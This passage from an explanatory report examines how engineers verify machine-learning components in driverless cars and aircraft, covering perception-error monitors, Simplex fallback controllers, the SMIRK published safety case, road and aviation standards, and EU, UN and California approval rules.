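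The delay of 11.2 steps applies only if engineers know how errors are distributed in unfamiliar conditions. In a separate comparison, Guo and Su measured a delay of 8.2 steps with this knowledge and 12.4 without it, both at a false-alarm rate of about 3.5%. Engineers can't know this about a hazard that nobody has thought of, so the longer delay is more realistic.

### Do monitors catch the model's mistakes?

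Dario and colleagues tested three monitors on a network that finds the runway in images of an aircraft's landing approach. The first uses separate sensors to check that the aircraft's position and attitude are within the permitted range. The second rejects images with unusual brightness, saturation, edges or entropy (a measure of how varied the pixels are). The third rejects images that produce unusual features inside the network. By a strict standard, the network made an error on 20.2% of the 2,212 synthetic test images.

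Together, the three monitors caught about half of the errors but also rejected many images that the network had processed correctly. The table, calculated from the published rates, shows how well they separated good images from bad ones.

| Monitor | Images rejected | Errors among rejected images | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 20.2% |
| Position and attitude | 20.5% | 22% | 19.6% |
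| Image statistics | 19.1% | 21% | 19.9% |
| Internal features | 10.6% | 38% | 18.1% |
| All three | 40.8% | 24% | 17.7% |

If a monitor rejected images at random, about 20% of the rejected images would contain errors. The position and image-statistics monitors did little better. However, the position monitor is meant to enforce the operational design domain, not to predict errors, and the test images showed clear daylight. When the researchers added heavy artificial fog, the image-statistics monitor caught 96% of the errors, but only by rejecting about 95% of all images. Dario and colleagues acknowledge that such monitors still reject too many images for safety-critical use.

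A monitor can do better if it learns from the model's mistakes. Zimmermann and colleagues trained one on photographs labelled by whether a detector had missed a person. It compares the detector's internal features with those of DINO, a network trained separately on general images, and raises an alarm when the two don't match. The detector found 64.3% of people in ordinary photographs and 84.5% in the images the monitor accepted, with the monitor's threshold set for 5% false alarms. The nearest-neighbour score, which uses only the detector's own features, raised the figure to just 65.1%. Part of the larger gain could come from rejecting crowded scenes, where a detector is more likely to miss someone, but a car in a city centre has to process those scenes too.

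*Safety-Relevant AI-Based System Robustification with Neural Network Ensembles*, by Aldomà, Brando and colleagues, describes a system that can leave an image unclassified. It uses three small networks trained to classify German road signs, each with a companion network that either accepts its answer or passes the image on. A single network misclassified 37.5% of the test images. The full system misclassified 7.9% and left 28.0% unclassified. The first network alone would have classified about a quarter of those unclassified images correctly. More accurate networks recognise over 95% of German road signs without leaving any unclassified, so improving a weak model can help more than adding a monitor to it.

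### A simple controller in reserve

In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), the computer scientist Lui Sha described the Simplex architecture, which can keep a vehicle safe without detecting whether its complex controller is wrong. The complex controller normally drives, but the system switches to a simple controller that engineers have verified before the vehicle reaches a state from which the simple controller could not recover. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, whose main flight controller has a backup based on the older, simpler control laws of the Boeing 747.

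Consider a car that approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s under the control of a neural network. The simple controller brakes at 6 m/s². The switching rule runs every 0.05 seconds, and the network can accelerate the car at up to 3 m/s², which adds at most 0.15 m/s before the next check. The network may stay in control only if the distance d to the obstacle satisfies:

d ≥ (v + 0.15)²/12 + 0.05(v + 0.15)

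At 20 m/s, this is about 34.8 metres. Beyond that distance, the network can give any command, even full acceleration towards the obstacle, and the simple controller can still stop the car in time. The engineers have to show that:

- the simple controller can stop the car from every state in which the rule hands over, including on a wet road if the operational design domain allows rain
- the rule always acts early enough, allowing for delays in the computer and the brakes
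- the measurements of distance and speed are accurate within a known margin
- a crash of the network's software can't block the switch

Engineers only have to verify the simple controller and the rule, perhaps with a safety certificate such as a barrier function. The network needs no proof of safety, so they can retrain it, make it larger or replace it with a support vector machine, and the safety argument still holds. The network still needs ordinary testing, because a car that brakes hard every few minutes is unpleasant and likely to be hit from behind.

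The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System in the F-16 fighter works on a similar principle, although the complex controller is a human pilot. It continuously calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up. If that path comes too close to the ground on a stored terrain map, the system carries out the manoeuvre. The US Air Force began using it in 2014 and by 2020 had credited it with saving at least eight pilots. The system doesn't have to detect whether the pilot is unconscious or disoriented, since it needs only the aircraft's position, its motion and the map.

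### When stopping is dangerous

Simplex requires a fallback that leads to a safe state, and in a car park the car can stop almost anywhere. All About Industries' *Autonomous Driving AI Pulls the Emergency Brake* describes a six-person shuttle at the University of Magdeburg that makes a controlled stop when fog, rain, snow or vegetation disturbs its sensors too much. The researchers say it detected fog very reliably and sometimes stopped as a precaution under extreme conditions, but they give no detection or false-alarm rates. A few unnecessary stops by a small shuttle on a test site do little harm, but the same policy would be dangerous in fast traffic.

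On a freeway, a driver approaching a stopped car at 30 m/s who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs 120 metres to stop. If a bend hides the stopped car until 80 metres, the driver hits it at about 22 m/s. To avoid leaving the car stopped in a lane, the fallback has to keep it moving until it reaches the hard shoulder or an exit. The fallback then has to find the lane markings, detect vehicles in the next lane and judge whether the shoulder is clear. These tasks probably need learned models, which would make the supposedly simple fallback nearly as hard to verify as the controller it replaces. Handing over to a person also takes time. If a passenger needs five seconds to look up and take the wheel, the car travels 150 metres at 30 m/s.

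An airbag has no safe fallback, because both firing and not firing can injure someone. If the control unit detected an unfamiliar input, it would still have only those two options, so engineers have to determine beforehand which one it should default to.

A fallback that is usually safe, such as pulling over, can sometimes be the wrong choice. In October 2023 a driverless car operated by Cruise struck a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. The Cruise car stopped, but its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car began to pull over. The woman was underneath and was dragged about 6 metres.

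### When the monitor and the model fail together

The Cruise software chose its fallback based on a false picture of the scene. The braking example has the same weakness, because its rule depends on the distance to the obstacle. If a camera network supplies that distance and misses a sofa in the lane, the rule operates as if the road were clear and never hands over control. Simplex protects against a bad decision about a detected obstacle, but not against a failure to detect one.

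A monitor is less likely to share a model's errors if engineers give it separate information. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) describes a model that estimates an aircraft's position on a runway from one camera and has to reject images taken more than 10 metres from the centreline. If the same estimate is used to decide whether to reject an image, an error in it can hide the violation. The paper assumes that the position used for the check comes from satellite positioning and motion sensors, so a misleading image can't affect it.

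A second network provides some independence even if it uses the same camera. Zimmermann and colleagues designed their monitor to raise an alarm when either network produces meaningless features, because two random lists of 64 numbers almost never match. But if both networks miss a person in a dark coat at dusk, each can produce ordinary features for an empty road, and the monitor may not raise an alarm.

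Suppose a model misses one obstacle in 1,000 and its monitor fails to flag one in 100 of those misses. Then one obstacle in 100,000 is missed without being flagged. If the monitor instead fails on half of the misses because it depends on the same poor image as the model, the figure is one in 2,000. To find out which figure is more accurate, engineers have to test the monitor on the model's actual misses, and collecting enough of them takes longer as the model improves.

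Waymo's recalls show which failures a switching rule could have prevented. In the school-bus cases, the cars slowed or stopped for the bus and then drove on. A simple rule that kept them stationary while the red lights were flashing could have overridden that decision, provided the cars still recognised the lights. In the Phoenix work zones, the cars did not recognise the closure signs, so a rule that relied on the same recognition would also have failed. A live map of closed lanes could have triggered a fallback there, but only if road crews had entered the closure before the first car arrived.

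## What evidence do standards and regulators accept?

Engineers combine the results of tests, proofs, simulations and road driving in a safety case, which consists of claims, evidence for each claim, arguments that connect the two, and the assumptions behind them. For example, engineers could claim that a linear support vector machine never fires the airbag when the peak deceleration is at most 10 g and the change of speed is at most 10 km/h. The evidence is a calculation that the highest score in that region is 15, below the 20 that must be exceeded for the airbag to fire. The argument is that this calculation covers every input in the region. The assumptions are that the accelerometer is accurate and that the airbag unit runs the weights the engineers checked.

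Each assumption needs its own evidence, such as a calibration record for the accelerometer, so a full safety case is a large tree. The top claim is that the vehicle is acceptably safe for a stated use, and engineers split it into narrower claims until they can support each one directly.

This is harder for a camera network, because no calculation covers every image. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) provides argument templates for learned models and a process for producing the evidence. The method, developed at the University of York, has six stages. Engineers define the model's role in the system, write its safety requirements, collect the data, train the model, verify it on data not used in its development, and test it inside the complete system.

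### SMIRK, a published safety case

Manufacturers rarely publish a complete safety case. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, published one for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs only in a driving simulator. They produced all 34 documents that AMLAS prescribes.

SMIRK's radar first detects an object ahead. If the car would reach it in less than four seconds, a neural network with about 7.5 million parameters looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. If it finds one, a second network compresses that part of the image into 1,024 numbers and tries to reconstruct it. A poor reconstruction suggests that the training data contained nothing similar, so SMIRK rejects the object as out-of-distribution. If the object passes this check and a few simple plausibility rules (for instance, a pedestrian can't be in mid-air), SMIRK brakes as hard as it can.

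SMIRK must brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Missing a pedestrian can be fatal unless the driver brakes in time. Braking for a harmless object can also be fatal, and the driver can't prevent it. The researchers therefore set numerical limits on missed pedestrians and false detections, and required SMIRK to recognise upright pedestrians of any size, appearance or pose.

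The data had to be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate, and the researchers set specific criteria for each. For completeness, the images had to show pedestrians at 10 to 100 metres, from every angle, standing still or moving at up to 15 km/h. For accuracy, the box around a pedestrian could be at most 10% larger than necessary. The researchers then simulated 4,928 scenes with a pedestrian and 100 with a simple shape such as a cone or a cube.

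The simulator had only eight human figures, and each appeared in just one dataset. Three were used for training, two for the developers' own tests, and three (a businesswoman, a child and a male road worker) for the final verification. Engineers who had not helped develop the model ran the final verification on 208,884 images.

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With out-of-distribution check |
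|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | at most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

SMIRK could not meet its requirements without the check, because the detector alone produced too many false detections. The check rejected every simple shape, but it also rejected many pedestrians. Within 50 metres, it raised the number of images with a missed pedestrian from 165 to 2,927. In the developers' own tests, it had raised that number only from 173 to 193, so they had little warning before the final verification.

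About 92% of the additional misses were images of the road worker. Each of the three figures appears in roughly 29,000 images within 50 metres, so SMIRK missed about 9% of those showing the worker. SMIRK met the 7% limit on average but exceeded it for the worker. The rejections probably occurred because nobody in the training data wears work clothes. Borg and colleagues checked the limits separately for the child, whom they considered the most difficult case, but not for the worker.

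The last row of the table is also doubtful. The results section gives the limit for sequences with two or more misses as 3%, but the original requirement sets it at 1%. One of these figures is presumably a mistake, and if the 1% limit is correct, SMIRK failed the requirement.

The researchers tested the whole SMIRK system in 25 simulated scenes with a pedestrian and 13 with a simple shape. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity for all 25 pedestrians, including a road worker in four scenes, and never braked for a shape. It avoided a collision in 23 of the 25 pedestrian scenes; in the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres away. SMIRK also passed when the researchers repeated the scenes with small random changes.

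A miss in one image therefore doesn't always stop SMIRK from braking. But once the check has rejected an object, SMIRK ignores it for the rest of the scene, so a single false rejection can cause a collision. The 25 scenes are too few to show how often this happens. Even if they were a random sample, no failures in 25 scenes would show only that the failure rate is at most 11%, with 95% confidence.

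The researchers acknowledge several gaps in SMIRK. Its operational design domain is a country road in clear daylight, empty except for at most one pedestrian, with a speed limit of 70 km/h. SMIRK isn't designed to detect anyone sitting or lying on the road. The simulated scenery hardly varies, so the detector has been exposed to very few things other than pedestrians. All pedestrians have the same radar signature, all the children are boys, and all the road workers are men. The out-of-distribution check is so unreliable at close range that the researchers switched it off below 10 metres. They warn that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

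Borg and colleagues conclude that their evidence is sufficient for this narrow domain. Their results for the road worker make that conclusion hard to accept, but outsiders can find the problem only because the researchers published such detailed results.

### What the road-vehicle standards require

ISO 26262 covers hazards that result from malfunctions. For a learned model, these malfunctions include a bug in the code that runs it or a memory fault that changes one of its weights. A detector that runs as designed but misses a pedestrian in a dark coat has not malfunctioned in this sense.

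ISO 21448, published as a full standard in 2022, covers that kind of failure. Engineers identify conditions, such as low sun, that could trigger dangerous behaviour and test how the vehicle responds to them. They then look for dangerous scenarios that nobody had listed and estimate how likely the vehicle is to encounter more of them. If the remaining risk is too high, they must modify the function. The standard includes foreseeable misuse by the driver but excludes deliberate attacks.

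ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adapts this work to AI in road vehicles. Engineers have to derive safety requirements for the model, specify and check its data, analyse its errors and present the evidence in a structured argument. They also have to keep monitoring the model after release. The document is a "publicly available specification" (PAS), which ISO can publish faster than a full international standard.

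UL 4600 covers the safety case for a whole driverless vehicle. According to the National Academies, it requires developers to support every safety claim with evidence and reasoning. It also gives long lists of topics that the safety case must address, and requires independent assessment.

None of the four sets a maximum error rate for a pedestrian detector, so each company has to choose and defend its own. They also give no preference to support vector machines over neural networks, though the choice affects what evidence a company can offer. It can submit a plot of every possible decision for a two-input airbag classifier, but has to rely mainly on tests for a camera network.

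### Evidence that nobody can yet supply

The National Academies identify several gaps that a company can't close just by following a standard. One is that engineers can't check some of a monitor's assumptions before deploying it. To measure how well a monitor detects unfamiliar objects, they need a sample of such objects and have to assume that it represents what the vehicle will meet. SMIRK's sample consisted of five simple shapes. Its perfect record on the cubes and pyramids in the final verification is very little evidence that it would recognise a deer or a fallen mattress as unfamiliar.

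Another gap is that a model's confidence may not match its accuracy. If it predicts a pedestrian's path with 99% confidence, for example, such predictions should be right 99% of the time. Engineers can adjust the confidence values with fairly little data, but the data must resemble what the vehicle will encounter in use. The National Academies also want better test data and better tools for explaining a model's output, because engineers need both to find spurious cues that the model relies on.

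Their most serious finding is that learned components are not yet good enough for safety-critical use, because the statistical methods behind them give too little weight to rare events. They recommend redesigning these components to maintain a verified level of accuracy throughout the operational design domain. This is the right goal, but verifying it takes far more test data than measuring average accuracy. They also want developers to collect data on the new kinds of object that will keep appearing on the road, and to retrain the model. Engineers then have to update the safety case after each retraining.

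### Learned components in aircraft

Aviation regulators have started with functions that leave a person in charge. According to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning, in which the system assists a human. A network that highlights the runway for a pilot would be Level 1. In 2024 EASA extended the guidance to Level 2, in which a person and an AI system work as a team. In November 2025 it proposed formal specifications for both levels. These specifications would not cover a system that lands the aircraft without human supervision.

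A joint working group of two standards organisations, SAE International and EUROCAE, is writing a development and certification process for learned components, numbered ARP6983 at SAE and ED-324 at EUROCAE. The document concentrates on models that engineers train before installation and that don't continue learning in flight. This makes certification easier, because the authority examines the same model that flies.

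Both EASA's specifications and the joint standard were still drafts at the start of 2026. EASA also planned a second proposal to apply its specifications to particular areas of aviation, so the full set of rules seems unlikely to be final by the end of 2026. Driverless taxis already carry passengers on public roads, although road regulators' methods for validating a learned model are no more complete than those of aviation regulators.

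### Approval before sale in Europe

In the European Union, a manufacturer needs approval for each type of vehicle before selling it. A national authority grants this approval after a technical service has examined the documents and carried out tests. For fully automated vehicles, the procedure is in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which suggests a target of one death per ten million hours of operation but lets manufacturers use a different measure if they can justify it. By the 3/n rule, showing that a vehicle meets the suggested target from driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death, or 750 million miles at 25 mph. No manufacturer can do that before its first sale, so the case for approval has to depend on simulation, track tests and argument.

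On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that an automated vehicle must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. Manufacturers need an audited safety management system that covers the vehicle's whole life. They must combine simulation with track tests and real-road trials, and show that their test environments, including simulators, are credible. After approval, they must monitor and report the vehicle's performance. The vehicle must also record safety-relevant data.

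Reports differ on when the rules take effect. WAM expected them to take effect in about a month, while a summary on the page for The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027. The later date is more plausible for the UN regulation that countries use to approve vehicles before sale, because countries have six months to object to it.

The forum also adopted a separate global technical regulation, which countries can write into their own law without introducing approval before sale. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) lists China, the EU, Britain, the United States, Canada and Japan as the regulation's developers. China plans to base mandatory national standards on it and add more detailed technical requirements.

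### Self-certification and California's permits

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards. NHTSA does not approve vehicles before sale, and no federal standard tests a driverless car's overall ability to drive. If NHTSA later finds a safety defect, it can require a recall. Much of the evidence federal regulators act on therefore comes from vehicles already in service, as it did in Waymo's recalls.

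States can add their own conditions. California's DMV released new autonomous vehicle rules on 28 April 2026. Wilson, Mizerak and colleagues describe the safety case as a central feature of the rules in *California’s New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment*. The DMV can evaluate the safety case, refuse a permit, or revoke one if the vehicles present an unreasonable risk. Companies also need a modified permit for various technical and operational changes.

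A company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply for commercial deployment. FreightWaves' *Autonomous truck gold rush or California dreaming?* reports that each phase requires a safety case and a minimum distance. The minimum for light vehicles is 50,000 miles per phase. Heavy trucks need 500,000 miles before commercial deployment, including 100,000 in California.

These distances are too short to show that a vehicle is as safe as a human driver. With no crashes in 50,000 miles, the 95% upper limit is 60 crashes per million miles, about 30 times the human rate of reported crashes. With none in 500,000 miles, the limit is still about three times the human rate. Driving them can expose frequent faults, but the safety case has to provide most of the evidence about serious accidents.

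The rules also give the DMV more information once vehicles are in service. Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules* describes a car that made an illegal U-turn in front of police, who couldn't issue a citation because it had no driver. Officers can now send a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer. According to FreightWaves, the manufacturer must report the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the vehicle put others in danger. The DMV can also restrict part of a company's operations, as it did when it barred Waymo from freeways.

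The future of the truck rules is less certain. The Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, have sued over them, according to CBS News' *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules*. *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules* (Lockridge, August 2026) reported that Aurora and Kodiak were among the first companies with permission to test heavy trucks.

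### Can a safety case justify a conclusion chosen in advance?

The people who write a safety case usually want to sell or operate the vehicle. In 2011 Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, warned that a team asked to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for supporting evidence and overlook contrary evidence. She recommended that engineers try to show the system is unsafe instead.

The best-known example is the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The safety case, completed the year before, had missed the fire hazard. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people responsible had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this.

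Supporters of safety cases reply that independent assessors can correct this bias. UL 4600 requires an independent assessment, and the UN rules require audits. But the Nimrod safety case also had an independent adviser, and SMIRK's separate verification team concluded that the system met every requirement. Assessors need the raw results, enough time to analyse them, and the authority to refuse approval. They should write down specific reasons why a claim could be false and require an answer to each. For SMIRK, one reason would be that the out-of-distribution check might reject people wearing clothes that don't appear in the training data, which the researchers already had the test results to check.

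Another reply is to track indicators in service that show whether the assumptions still hold. Suppose a safety case assumes that a car wrongly enters at most one in 10,000 closed lanes it encounters. If that were true, the chance of three or more such entries in the fleet's first 5,000 encounters would be at most about 1.4%. A company that sees three should restrict the cars and revise the safety case, even if nobody has been hurt. This works only if the company counts every closed lane its cars encounter and gives regulators the total.
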